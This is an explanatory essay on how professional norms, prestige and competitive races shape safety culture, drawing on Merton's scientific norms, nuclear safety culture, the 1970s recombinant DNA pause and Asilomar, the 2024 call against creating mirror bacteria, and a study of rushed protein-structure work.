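# How professional norms and researchers' values shape safety culture in competitive technology fields

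## Norms, prestige, safety culture and races

Safety culture is the shared attitudes and habits that determine how much attention an organisation gives to safety when safety conflicts with other goals. In science and engineering it depends partly on laws and budgets, and partly on what researchers care about and expect of one another. Those expectations are harder to uphold in fields that reward speed. Biologists faced this problem in the 1970s when genetic engineering arrived, and aircraft makers and nuclear operators have faced it for decades. In 2026 it is pressing at frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general AI models. People in all these fields often say that safety should come first, but whether they act accordingly varies a great deal. A few concepts from sociology, economics and safety engineering help explain why.

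### A value, a norm and an incentive

An engineer reviewing the bracket that holds an aircraft's fuel pump might think the fatigue tests were too short. She might also believe that nobody should die to keep a project on schedule. That belief is a researcher value, which is something an individual considers important whether or not colleagues share or enforce it.

Now suppose that her colleagues expect anyone with such a doubt to speak up, and would blame her if she kept quiet and the bracket cracked. They share a professional norm, a rule of conduct that members of a profession expect one another to follow and enforce by approval, blame or exclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* similarly describes norms as a group's rules about what is allowed, required or forbidden, enforced by social sanctions. Her bonus, which the firm pays if the aircraft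 ships by June, is an incentive rather than a norm. It gives her a reason to stay silent whatever she or anyone else thinks of silence.

An engineer can care deeply about safety and still work among people who treat late objections as disloyalty. Hiring more people like her may not help much, because most people follow a norm only while they expect enough others to follow it too. If she sees three colleagues sign drawings they privately doubt, refusing to sign starts to seem to her like a pointless sacrifice.

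Professional norms shape researchers' incentives, because much of what a researcher can gain comes through prestige, the esteem of peers, which brings jobs, funding and influence. Ringelberg (2026), in *The value of credit in science*, argues that scientists esteem one another for doing what a good scientist does. When much of the community esteems the same person, that person has prestige, and career opportunities follow because hiring committees apply roughly the same idea of a good scientist. Prizes and citations let more people know who is esteemed. Ringelberg gives the example of a prize for plagiarism, which would presumably tempt nobody, since winning it would show peers that the winner had behaved badly. The argument is conceptual and includes no measurements, but it implies that a new award for careful work on safety will advance careers only if peers think, or come to think, that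 careful work is what good researchers do.

### What scientists expect of one another

The American sociologist Robert Merton wrote the classic account of the norms of science. *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942) named four: universalism, communism (meaning common ownership, and now often called "communalism"), disinterestedness and organized skepticism. Three decades later Ian Mitroff, of the University of Pittsburgh's business school, paired each with a counternorm, a rule that people follow even though it opposes an official norm of science. The pairs below follow Mitroff's list as reproduced in *Scientific norms and counter-norms* (2023), a set of university course notes.

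| Norm | What scientists expect under it | Counternorm | What they expect under that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | Judge a claim by impersonal criteria, whoever makes it | Particularism | Judge a claim largely by who makes it |
| Communism | Treat findings as common property and publish them | Solitariness | Keep control of one's discoveries, in secret if need be |
| Disinterestedness | Seek satisfaction and prestige by serving science as a whole | Interestedness | Seek them by serving one's own circle of colleagues |
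| Organized skepticism | Scrutinise all work, including one's own | Organized dogmatism | Believe one's own findings utterly and doubt everyone else's |

Merton distinguished these norms from motives. Scientists need not be unselfish to meet the norm of disinterestedness. They may work from curiosity, ambition or kindness, but the institution controls how they act on those motives. Merton thought fraud was almost absent from science, but he saw no good evidence that scientists were more honest than anyone else. He thought the more likely explanation was that fellow experts could check the results. If he was right, norms hold best where peers can see breaches. A norm against skipping safety checks would then be hard to maintain, since a skipped check often leaves no trace until something fails.

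None of the four norms concerns harm to people outside science. Merton later added a footnote saying that the Hiroshima explosion had jarred many more scientists into awareness of the social consequences of their work. The norm of communism, taken strictly, works against caution. Merton observed that scientists condemn the suppression of a discovery even when the person has no ulterior motive. He gave the example of Henry Cavendish, whom people admired for his genius but faulted for not publishing. A biologist who withholds a dangerous result today could be faulted in the same way.

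The evidence for the counternorms comes from *Norms and Counter-Norms in a Select Group of the Apollo Moon Scientists* (1974), for which Mitroff spent three and a half years following 42 of the most prestigious scientists who studied the lunar rocks. *On the Fundamental Importance of the Social Psychology of Research*, Mitroff's report on the same study, describes four rounds of interviews between Apollo missions. Nearly all the scientists laughed at the idea of the dispassionate observer. "The disinterested scientist is a myth," one told Mitroff, adding that such a person probably wouldn't be much of a scientist. Several argued that without commitment nobody would have the energy to push a hard project through, and that science needs people to argue each side.

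Mitroff granted that many of these reasons might be rationalisations, and one interviewee warned that lunar physics was not typical of science, because theorists dominated it. So the study does not show how common the counternorms are elsewhere. *Investigating the links between questionable research practices, scientific norms and organisational culture*, a later survey, found that a small majority of researchers were committed to three of Merton's norms, with less clear support for disinterestedness. But the interviews do show that eminent scientists could break an official norm openly and defend the breach as good practice, and any written code of conduct meant to protect the public has to take that into account.

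### Credit for being first, and races

Merton traces secrecy in science, a profession that prizes openness, to the way scientists are rewarded. Discoverers have no right to control the use of a law or theory, so recognition is the only property right they have left. They get it for originality, which leads to fights over who came first, such as the one between the supporters of Newton and Leibniz over the calculus. Recognition also depends on publication, so the same reward leads scientists to share their results once they are finished but guard them until then.

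Philosophers of science use the term "priority rule" for the arrangement in which the first person to make a contribution gets all the credit. Ringelberg's explanation is that scientists esteem discovery, and a runner-up has discovered nothing new. The rule is simple enough that theorists use it to build formal models of scientific communities.

It also turns research into a race, meaning a contest in which the first to finish gains much more than the others, so delay is a serious disadvantage. A priority race is a race in which scientists compete to publish a discovery first. Companies also race for customers or investment.

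The larger the gap in value between first and second place, the more a laboratory loses by delaying for safety. In a hypothetical race, two laboratories are equally likely to finish first, and one considers a month of extra safety checks that would cut its chance of winning from 50% to 20%. If first place is worth 100 and second place 90, the month lowers the laboratory's expected payoff by 30% of the difference, or 3. If second place is worth only 10, the same checks against the same hazard lower it by 27.

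If both laboratories take the month, though, the odds go back to even and neither loses ground to the other. A competitor loses much less by being cautious when its rivals are cautious too. This creates a difficulty for a safety-first norm, the professional norm that people slow or stop doubtful work even when they lose speed, money or credit by doing so. Each side needs some reason to believe that the other will follow the norm, and the counternorm of secrecy makes such a reason hard to find.

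### Safety culture: the definition and what lies beneath it

The phrase "safety culture" comes from nuclear power. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), an expert panel that advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), introduced it in a 1986 report on the review of that April's Chernobyl reactor explosion. The panel expanded on the term in 1988 but left its meaning open to interpretation. Its fourth report, *Safety Culture* (INSAG-4, 1991), defined the term as the "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" that ensures that safety issues at a nuclear plant get, "as an overriding priority", the "attention warranted by their significance".

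INSAG holds that safety culture depends on both organizations and individuals. Management has to supply a framework that includes a published policy of putting safety ahead of production and project schedules if necessary, enough experienced staff to work without undue haste, and internal safety units that report to senior managers. Staff have to bring a questioning attitude, because people can follow a good procedure mechanically and miss what is wrong. An engineer's doubts about an aircraft do little good unless she raises them and someone has the authority to delay it.

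The panel also predicted that everyone in the industry would say, "But this is what we do already". It therefore proposed looking for visible signs of the underlying attitudes, and an appendix offers questions for self-examination. The IAEA's *Developing Safety Culture in Nuclear Activities* (1998) later sorted organisations into three stages. In the first, managers see safety as an outside demand, chiefly from regulators. In the second, good safety performance becomes one of the organisation's own goals, and in the third, people assume that they can always improve it. An organisation may show signs of several stages at once.

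Edgar Schein, an emeritus professor at MIT's Sloan School of Management, had a more probing way to get past the stock reply. His *National and Occupational Culture Factors in Safety Culture* (2014) distinguished three levels of any culture. Artifacts are what an organisation displays, such as its atmosphere and how people visibly behave. Espoused values are what it professes. Tacit assumptions are what members take for granted and usually leave unstated, and Schein held that these determine daily behaviour. Most American organisations, for example, profess teamwork but pay people individually. Asking why reveals the assumption that only an individual can really be accountable.

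Schein preferred group interviews to questionnaires for finding such assumptions. A consultant colleague would ask workers to name an important rule, then ask whether it was ever all right to break it, and why. In one New York case, workers had stopped wearing safety glasses in manholes on a hot day because the glasses steamed up and they couldn't see what they were doing. Schein also saw power company employees break rules both to meet management's targets and for the satisfaction of an efficient, elegant job. Pressure from management is therefore only one reason people break rules, and a researcher's pride in quick, clever work can weaken a safety rule even without competition.

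Schein doubted that a whole organisation has one safety culture. Executives think first about finances, engineers want as many safety defences as possible but have limited budgets, and operators want enough staff to cope with surprises. The evidence is mostly anecdotes from a long consulting career, so it doesn't show how often professed and assumed values differ. But it is a reason to look beyond a company's safety policy to its promotions, its deadlines and its treatment of people who object.

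### Why one survey cannot separate career stage from generation

If engineers and executives can differ about safety, so can the young and the old. Surveys of scientists often compare juniors with seniors, and a gap between them is easy to misread. Bell (2020), in *Age Period Cohort analysis*, a review of the statistical problem, sets out three ways in which people's views can come to differ. Applied to a profession, they are these:

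- A career-stage effect is a difference that comes from how far along a person is in a career. A junior researcher might worry less after promotion.
- A generation effect is a difference between people who entered the field at different times, and it stays with them as they age.
- A period effect is a change that reaches everyone in the field at the same time, as news of an accident might.

In a single survey, the senior researchers are also the people who entered the field earlier, so the effect of seniority can't be separated from the effect of when they entered. A second survey seems like the obvious solution. The invented results below give the share of researchers who worry about harm from their field in two surveys ten years apart, so that the seniors of 2026 are the juniors of 2016.

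| | Juniors | Seniors |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 60% | 40% |
| 2026 | 80% | 60% |

One reading is that each generation kept its view. The juniors of 2016 were at 60% and, as the seniors of 2026, they still are, while each new generation arrives 20 points more worried than the last. On the other reading the generations do not differ at all. Everyone's worry rose by 20 points over the decade, and ageing from junior to senior lowered it by 20, so the people who moved up ended where they began. Both readings yield exactly the same four numbers, and so do many others:

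| Effect of becoming senior | Change in everyone over the decade | Difference between a generation and the one before |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +20 |
| −20 | +20 | 0 |
| −10 | +10 | +10 |
| +10 | −10 | +30 |

In the last row, seniority makes people *more* worried, so the data do not determine even the direction of the career-stage effect. Bell gives the general rule that raising the career-stage and generation effects by any amount and lowering the period effect by the same amount does not change the predictions, because a person's age is always the current year minus the year of birth.

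More surveys do not remove the difficulty. *Digital exclusion among middle-aged and older adults in China* (2026) used three national surveys from 2011 to 2022 and still found a continuous range of explanations that fit the data equally well. It narrowed the range by assuming, among other things, that exclusion rises with age and falls over time. Bell thinks the only honest way to proceed is to state such assumptions openly and defend them on grounds outside the data. Sudden changes are easier to explain than steady trends, since a jump in worry across every group just after an accident is hard to attribute to ageing.

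The invented figures leave out people who quit the profession. If the most worried juniors leave, the seniors ten years later will look calmer as a group, even though nobody has changed their mind.

If younger researchers worry more because of their generation, the field will grow more cautious as its older members retire. But if they worry more because they are early in their careers, their worry will have faded by the time they run the laboratories.

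Biologists, aircraft engineers and AI researchers work under very different rules, but three questions apply to all of them. What earns prestige in the field, and how does that change? Who worries about harm, and do they still worry as they become more senior? When most people say safety should come first, what blocks a safety-first norm?

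## Genetic engineering: a research pause led by eminent biologists

In June 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student at Stanford University, described her laboratory's plans during a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory. Her supervisor, the biochemist Paul Berg, wanted to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in some animals, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a young researcher at Cold Spring Harbor, feared that if SV40 turned out to cause cancer in people, bacteria carrying its genes might spread the disease. He telephoned Berg and urged him to drop the experiment.

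According to Time's 1970s article *Doomsday*, Berg listened politely to Pollack but saw no cause for alarm. Many laboratory workers had handled SV40 without ill effects, and it had even got into some early polio vaccine. Berg recalled in an interview with Discover magazine that he told Pollack "to go to hell". But after calming down, he realised he couldn't be sure the experiment was safe, and he postponed it.

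Mertz was also worried. Distillations, a history of science magazine, describes her as proceeding cautiously before Pollack heard of the plan. The first people to worry were therefore a student and a junior scientist, neither of whom could have stopped anyone else's work, and even Berg could stop only his own.

### The letter of July 1974

By 1973 the question concerned many more laboratories than Berg's. Stanley Cohen at Stanford and Herbert Boyer at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) had found a fairly simple way to join pieces of DNA from different organisms and get bacteria to copy the result, which biologists call recombinant DNA. That summer, scientists at a Gordon Conference, one of a series of small research meetings, asked the National Academy of Sciences to consider the hazards. *The DNA Dilemma*, in Invention & Technology, recounts that Maxine Singer and Dieter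 Söll wrote to the Academy for them and that Berg formed a committee.

The committee met at MIT in April 1974 and decided to ask biologists everywhere to stop doing certain experiments. According to Time, the last comparable attempt at self-policing was in 1939, when a few physicists urged colleagues not to publish atomic results for fear that Germany would use them.

In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), a letter to the journal *Science*, Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. The other would link DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. Berg and his colleagues urged careful thought before putting ordinary animal DNA into bacteria, but did not ask for a halt. They also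 asked the director of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to set up an advisory committee to test the hazards and write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early in 1975.

Berg's group admitted that it was acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the pause might mean losing some worthwhile experiments. But the request was narrow, and the promised meeting meant nobody had to give up the work indefinitely.

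Scientists universally observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Johnson, who led research at the large drug maker Eli Lilly, later wrote that the company had also halted its own work until after the meeting.

### Asilomar and the NIH guidelines

The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast. About 140 people attended (Time counted 134 scientists, while the National Library of Medicine gives 150, plus lawyers). They disagreed sharply. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, had signed the letter but now wanted to lift the moratorium. The lawyers pointed out that scientists might face ruinous lawsuits if their bacteria made somebody ill, which helped the participants focus.

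Most participants could accept a sliding scale of containment. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), which Berg wrote with David Baltimore, Sydney Brenner, Richard Roblin and Singer, made containment part of the design of every experiment and matched it as closely as possible to the estimated risk. Physical containment ranged from careful work at an ordinary bench to sealed laboratories with lowered air pressure. Biological containment meant using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory and vectors (the small pieces of DNA that carry a foreign gene into a bacterium) that could not easily spread to other microbes.

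This scheme required only light precautions for joining DNA from species that already swap genes in nature. It postponed a few experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. Almost everyone else could go back to work at some level of containment, which gave researchers eager to resume a reason to agree with their more cautious colleagues.

NIH turned the scheme into detailed guidelines in June 1976, which set four levels of physical containment and three of biological containment. For the riskier work, a laboratory could use a weakened strain or vector only after NIH had certified it, and certification could delay a project for months.

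### Why biologists complied

Nobody could have fined a biologist for ignoring the 1974 letter, but a biologist who did so could lose standing because of who had signed it. The letter's footnotes trace the new techniques to researchers including Cohen, Boyer, Ronald Davis and David Hogness, all of whom signed. These four were among the people best placed to do the deferred experiments first, so they were giving up a lead. Berg told Discover that he had gone to "key people in the field", and such people also review papers and recommend candidates for jobs. If prestige comes from doing what peers think a good scientist does, as Ringelberg argues, a result obtained by breaking the pause would have brought little of it.

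The signatories acted partly to look good. A recollection on the interview site Web of Stories, apparently Watson's, includes the line "We wanted to seem like good guys." A norm can still work when people follow it for this reason, as long as others are watching.

In 1974 few laboratories had the skills for genetic engineering, and they depended on one another for materials, so they could see what the others were doing. Cohen asked laboratories that wanted his plasmid, a ring of bacterial DNA that served as a vector, to promise not to use it for hazardous experiments. With so few competitors, a laboratory could also be fairly confident that its rivals were waiting, so it had much less to lose by waiting too.

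From 1976, researchers also had a financial reason to follow the norm. NIH paid for much of the academic biomedical research in the United States and made compliance a condition of its grants. Some employees of AI companies have asked for a way to slow development, but no single funder has comparable leverage in that field.

Political pressure gave biologists another reason to regulate themselves. In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, halted the riskier recombinant DNA work there for several months. In 1977 Congress considered bills that would have put the whole field under federal law. Biologists lobbied hard against the bills, and their best argument was that they were already regulating themselves.

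### The race to clone the insulin gene

The same researchers were soon competing to get bacteria to make human insulin, genetic engineering's first great prize. People with diabetes then injected insulin from pigs and cattle, and whoever succeeded first could expect fame and perhaps a fortune. Teams at Harvard, UCSF and the City of Hope National Medical Center near Los Angeles played the key roles, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Sources of Medical Technology* (1995). Such a race can lower the quality of published results, an effect later measured in research on protein structures, and this one also strained a safety rule.

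Early in 1977, Axel Ullrich, a postdoctoral researcher at UCSF, cloned the rat insulin gene using a vector that NIH had not yet certified. A colleague, Peter Seeburg, cloned the rat growth hormone gene with the same vector. Their department chair, William Rutter, discussed the matter with NIH's deputy director and recommended that Ullrich destroy the insulin bacteria, which Ullrich did on 19 March. NIH certified a different vector on 18 April, and Ullrich cloned the gene again. On 23 May, Rutter and another laboratory director, Howard Goodman, announced the success at a press conference without mentioning the first attempt.

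Five weeks from certificate to press conference was very fast. The breach was public by 1 October, when Science News' *Insulin Gene Researchers Admit Breach of Rules* (1977) appeared. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported that scientists were questioning the group's "surprising speed" under such strict rules, and that a Harvard group was taking considerably longer over similar experiments. As a Harvard newspaper, the Crimson was not a neutral source. Still, Merton thought that scientists behave well largely because fellow experts can check their results, and in this case rivals could use the dates to check whether the group had followed a safety rule.

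The breach probably endangered nobody. The replacement vector was technically inferior and less safe than the one Ullrich had given up, and NIH certified the original that July. Scientists are tempted to bend a rule when they can be confident that the experiment is harmless and only the paperwork is late. Yet the UCSF group destroyed a result that had put it ahead in the race, so the rule had some force, though not enough to make Rutter and Goodman disclose the lapse while Congress was considering how to regulate their research. The threat of legislation gave biologists a reason both to comply and to keep quiet about violations.

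Compliance was harder on the Harvard team. To work with the human gene in 1978, it had to travel to a high-security laboratory at Porton Down in England, where contamination left it with rat insulin DNA instead. A team from City of Hope and Genentech, a company Boyer had co-founded in 1976, won the race and announced bacterial human insulin that September. They built the gene from chemicals rather than taking it from human cells, so they didn't have to work under the strictest containment.

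The NIH rules also did not directly bind Genentech, because they applied only to institutions that took NIH money. Johnson acknowledged that work on commercial insulin had begun before any federal guidelines existed for large-scale or commercial production. Companies could promise to follow the academic rules, and they had some reason to. Lilly, which developed Genentech's insulin into a product, needed regulators and the public to accept it, and Johnson described the steps Lilly took to win them over. But NIH had no grant to withdraw if a company broke the rules, and the most important contest in the field had moved partly to companies, where NIH had the least leverage.

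### Why NIH relaxed the rules

NIH revised its guidelines at the end of 1978, lowering many containment requirements and exempting some experiments. It relaxed the guidelines further over the next few years.

Johnson attributed the original strictness partly to the choice of participants, since most of the scientists invited to Asilomar were molecular biologists from government and universities. Johnson argued that restrictions inevitably loosened around the world once experts in infectious disease, containment and risk assessment contributed and laboratories had more practical experience. Specialists who met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977 concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become capable of causing an epidemic. NIH scientists then ran the sort of experiment that had worried Pollack. They put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and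 gave the live bacteria to mice, which did not become infected.

By then universities and companies also had money at stake in relaxing the rules, so it's hard to know how much of the change was due to their interests and how much to the evidence. The evidence has held up well, however, and nobody has traced an epidemic to recombinant *E. coli* in the decades since. The 1974 committee had asked for this kind of testing. Scientists are more likely to join a pause if they believe that reassuring results will end it, so the relaxation can be seen as part of how the norm works rather than as its failure.

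### What Asilomar left out

The organisers limited the agenda to laboratory safety. They left out biological weapons, although according to the Web of Stories recollection, people were already asking whether recombinant DNA might make germ warfare more effective. The Soviet Union was then building a secret weapons programme that would use the new methods. The organisers also left out commerce, although Stanford had applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's technique in November 1974, during the moratorium. Journalists attended, but the wider public had no real place. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium.

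Berg defended the narrow agenda over the years, saying that the meeting had only a few days, that safety was the urgent problem, and that arguments about ethics and weapons would have prevented any agreement. His defense has considerable merit, since the biologists at Asilomar knew how to match a laboratory's precautions to an experiment but had no authority over armies or patent law. But the narrow agenda also meant that the norm provided little guidance once commercial rewards grew, and the insulin race began within about two years.

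The disagreement has lasted, and *Asilomar Conference*, an encyclopedia entry, describes the meeting as a watershed in regulation whose broader implications are controversial. When about 300 people gathered at the same site in February 2025 for the fiftieth anniversary, the organisers included much of what their predecessors had excluded. The programme covered biological weapons, and ethicists, social scientists and people from industry took part alongside biologists. By making these changes, the organisers accepted much of the criticism, but they also made a binding agreement harder to reach, because the participants no longer belong to one small profession with one main funder.

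### The 2024 call not to create mirror bacteria

The anniversary meeting produced one statement similar in spirit to the 1974 call for a research pause. Participants signed an appeal that nobody create mirror life unless future research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks.

Many of the molecules of life can exist in left- and right-handed versions, like gloves, and all known organisms build their DNA and proteins from the same ones. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has yet made, would consist of the opposite versions. In December 2024 Adamala, Agashe and colleagues argued in *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life* that nobody should make one. Immune systems recognise germs largely by molecular shape, so people, animals and plants might have weak defences against a mirror germ. The viruses and predators that limit ordinary bacteria might not affect it. If it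 escaped and spread, the damage could be global and irreversible. The benefits looked small by comparison, since chemists can make useful mirror molecules without a living mirror cell.

This position is stricter than Asilomar's. Biologists in 1975 matched containment to risk, but Adamala and colleagues rejected containment as a solution. They wrote that accidents happen even in high-security laboratories and that other people could remove the original builders' safeguards. They said research aimed at making mirror bacteria should not be allowed and asked funders not to support it, but they wanted work on mirror molecules for medicine to continue.

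As in 1974, some of the people calling for restraint had wanted to do the work. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) counts 38 signatories. They included two Nobel laureates and 16 members of national academies, according to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*. Some had received a 2019 grant from the US National Science Foundation to "design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells" ($3 million according to Asimov Press, $4 million in other accounts). Most of the group were sceptical about the danger at first, and the biochemists Kate Adamala and Michael Kay were among those who changed their minds.

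The scientists who opposed creating mirror bacteria in 2024 gave up less than Berg's committee did. The 1974 letter stopped experiments that several laboratories were about to start. Mirror bacteria were still at least a decade away, and the signatories said nobody was actively trying to make them. A scientist who abstains from such distant work loses little to a rival. The call therefore shows that eminent researchers can still turn a field against a goal it once found attractive, but not whether the norm would hold if laboratories were competing to reach that goal.

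Some scientists think the alarm is overdone. Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, said in Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that mirror bacteria would compete badly and were unlikely to survive well. In BBC Science Focus' *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea*, David Perrin of the University of British Columbia cited animal studies in which small mirror molecules provoked strong immune responses. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, an April 2026 article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China makes mirror molecules, objects to a broad moratorium on early-stage research as premature. Experiments on mirror molecules that stop well short of a mirror cell could settle much of this, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy institute,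 is offering grants for them.

Institutions have mostly sided with the signatories. A conference at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June 2025 concluded that mirror organisms should not be created. UNESCO's bioethics committee went further and recommended a precautionary global moratorium (Ireland, *Danger in the mirror*, 2026). The US National Academies published workshop proceedings, *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), and the Carnegie Endowment has convened an international working group to draft policy.

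These bodies are not fully independent of one another. The signatories have organised their follow-up through the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which requested the National Academies workshop, supplies the secretariat for Carnegie's group and wrote the press release for the Paris conference. The support of Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety carries more weight because the committee examined the 2024 analysis independently and backed the key findings.

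Funders, who held much of the power in 1976, have acted unevenly. Several in the United States have said they will not fund attempts to create mirror life, or that the synthetic biology they support should avoid enabling it. One, Renaissance Philanthropy, published its refusal in November 2025. UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public funder, has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that could be misused, as Ireland notes.

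As of February 2026, no major scientific body had imposed a formal moratorium. That disappointed Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, who considers a halt to research aimed directly at mirror life "a simple ask". The harder dispute is over which earlier steps to restrict, because mirror versions of some of a cell's more complex parts would be useful for making drugs but would also bring a whole mirror cell closer. Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe, a policy research institute, says that many scientists and officials at first think self-regulation may be enough, but that many of the experts decide it isn't after she takes them through scenarios such as a new weapons race.

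In RAND's own proposals, *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) plan for the possibility that some people will ignore the norm because they reject the warnings, trust their own safeguards or want a weapon. They advise the United States to work out shared restraint with China early, to keep the research open, and to commit to not building mirror life even if it suspects that another country is trying. There is probably still time for that, because in November 2026 Glickstein and colleagues estimated in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* that the first mirror organism was perhaps 10 to 30 years away.

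## Protein structures: the measured cost of racing to publish

The insulin race suggests that competition can strain a rule, but one episode can't show how much care scientists usually give up in order to be first. In most fields nobody can measure how carefully a team worked, and teams that lose a race often drop the project without leaving a record. In *Race to the Bottom* (2025), the economists Ryan Hill of Northwestern University and Carolyn Stein of the University of California, Berkeley, studied a field without either problem, structural biology, in which researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. They found that work on the most important proteins was the most rushed and of the lowest quality.

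### Why the Protein Data Bank allows a test

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does in the body. To find the shape, a structural biologist usually grows the protein into crystals, puts them in a beam of X-rays, and builds a model of the atoms that fits the resulting pattern. Growing good crystals takes a lot of trial and error, and the model has to be adjusted repeatedly until the scientist decides it is good enough. A team in a hurry can therefore settle for a mediocre crystal or stop adjusting the model early.

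Since the late 1990s, most journals have required authors to deposit their structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. Each deposit stays secret until the paper comes out, or for a year if no paper does. The archive therefore records both the winners and the losers of races, including losers who never published.

Hill and Stein (2025) describe one such race in a companion study, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*. A team at Leiden University collected its X-ray data on a pair of joined proteins in February 2012, seven months before a team at the University of California, Irvine. But the Irvine team deposited its structure on 27 March 2013, a week before Leiden, and neither could see the other's work. Irvine's structure became public in June and Leiden's in August. Although the structures were nearly identical, Irvine's paper appeared in *Science* and Leiden's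 in the less prestigious *Journal of Molecular Biology*.

*Race to the Bottom* needed measures of four things:

| Quantity | How Hill and Stein measured it |
|---|---|
| Scientific potential | The citations one would expect a structure to attract, judging by what scientists knew beforehand, such as the species, the gene and the number of earlier papers on the protein |
| Competition | Whether two teams had both deposited nearly identical proteins before the first structure became public |
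| Working time | The time from collecting the X-ray data to depositing the structure |
| Quality | An index of three scores: the fineness of detail in the X-ray data, how well the model fits data held back for testing, and how few of the chain's bends have implausible angles |

Quality here means how carefully the work was done, not how interesting the protein is. The archive calculates or checks the quality scores itself, so authors can't inflate them. The other measures are rougher. Predicted citations account for only about 18% of the variation in actual citations, and the measure of working time leaves out the months a team spends growing crystals.

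### Better work against the risk of losing

In Hill and Stein's model, two scientists may be working on the same problem, and neither can see how far along the other is. Each decides how much to invest in getting started and then how long to work before publishing. Working longer improves the result, with diminishing returns, but gives the rival more time to finish first.

Hill and Stein derive the stopping point in an appendix. Let Q be the quality of the work and Q′ the rate at which it is still improving. A scientist without a rival works until Q′/Q falls to r, the rate at which delay reduces the value of a result. A scientist who may have a rival stops when

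Q′/Q = r + g(w − s) / (Δ[2w − g(w − s)])

Here g is the probability that the rival managed to start, w and s are the shares of a result's value that go to the winner and the runner-up, and Δ is the largest possible gap between their starting dates. The fraction on the right is the effect of the race. It grows when a rival is more likely or the winner's advantage is larger, and it vanishes when the winner and runner-up get equal shares. The larger it is, the sooner the scientist stops, while the work is still improving quickly. Someone who cared only about the knowledge, and not about who produced it, would follow the lone scientist's rule, so in this model a race always makes scientists stop too early.

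Important problems offer larger rewards, so scientists invest more in starting work on them, which makes a rival more likely. Work on the most important problems can therefore be expected to be the most rushed.

This example, with invented numbers, shows how much the runner-up's share matters. A result is worth 60 if the team publishes after 6 months and 100 if it publishes after 12. The risk that a rival publishes first is 10% at 6 months and 80% at 12.

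| Share of the value the loser keeps | Expected value of publishing after 6 months | Expected value of publishing after 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60 × (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3) = 55.8 | 100 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 44 |
| 80% | 60 × (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 58.8 | 100 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 84 |

The team does better by rushing if the loser keeps a 30% share and much better by waiting if the loser keeps 80%, although the team's chance of losing is the same in both cases. The two choices are equally good when the loser keeps about 46%.

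### Important proteins got poorer work

To test the model, Hill and Stein looked at about 16,000 structures from ordinary university and company laboratories, each the first of its kind in the archive. They compared proteins at the 90th percentile of potential with those at the 10th.

High-potential proteins were about 4 percentage points more likely to be in a race than low-potential ones, an increase of more than 60% on a base of about 6%. Teams finished them about two and a half months faster than low-potential proteins, which usually took 1.8 years. The quality of their structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. If the scores follow a bell curve, that is a drop from the middle to the bottom quarter.

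A gap of that size can matter to people outside the field. A rough structure may be enough to understand what a protein does, but designing a drug to fit the protein takes more detail. About 35% of the structures from ordinary laboratories missed a commonly cited resolution threshold for drug design, and about 45% missed one for how well the model fits the data. Hill and Stein also found that fewer drugs target proteins whose best available structure falls short of these thresholds.

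### Are important proteins simply harder?

Part of the quality gap could arise because important proteins are harder to solve, so that even an unhurried team would do worse on them. Large proteins are harder to solve well, but important proteins were not much larger than others, so the gap shrank by only about 10% when Hill and Stein adjusted for size.

Hill and Stein compared each laboratory head's projects with one another to test whether the lower quality arose because careless laboratories choose fashionable proteins. High-potential projects still had clearly lower quality than the same person's other projects. The difference in working time became smaller and was no longer statistically significant, so the evidence for poorer work is firmer than the evidence for faster work.

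A more demanding test used scientists with much less reason to race. From the early 2000s, NIH and other funders supported structural-genomics groups, which worked through large numbers of proteins to cover as many kinds of shape as possible. Their job was to deposit structures, and they published papers on 19% of them, compared with 83% for other laboratories. If important proteins are simply harder to work on, quality should have fallen with importance as steeply in these groups as it did elsewhere.

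Quality fell much less steeply in the structural-genomics groups. The two kinds of laboratory did about equally good work on low-potential proteins, and the gap grew as potential rose. After subtracting the decline in the structural-genomics groups, Hill and Stein attribute to competition a quality loss of 0.4 standard deviations and a reduction of about four months in working time. They consider this a conservative estimate, because the structural-genomics groups did publish some papers and may have cared a little about priority. But the comparison assumes that hidden difficulty rises with importance equally in both kinds of laboratory. That would be wrong if the structural-genomics groups gave up on stubborn proteins while laboratories hoping for a famous paper persisted.

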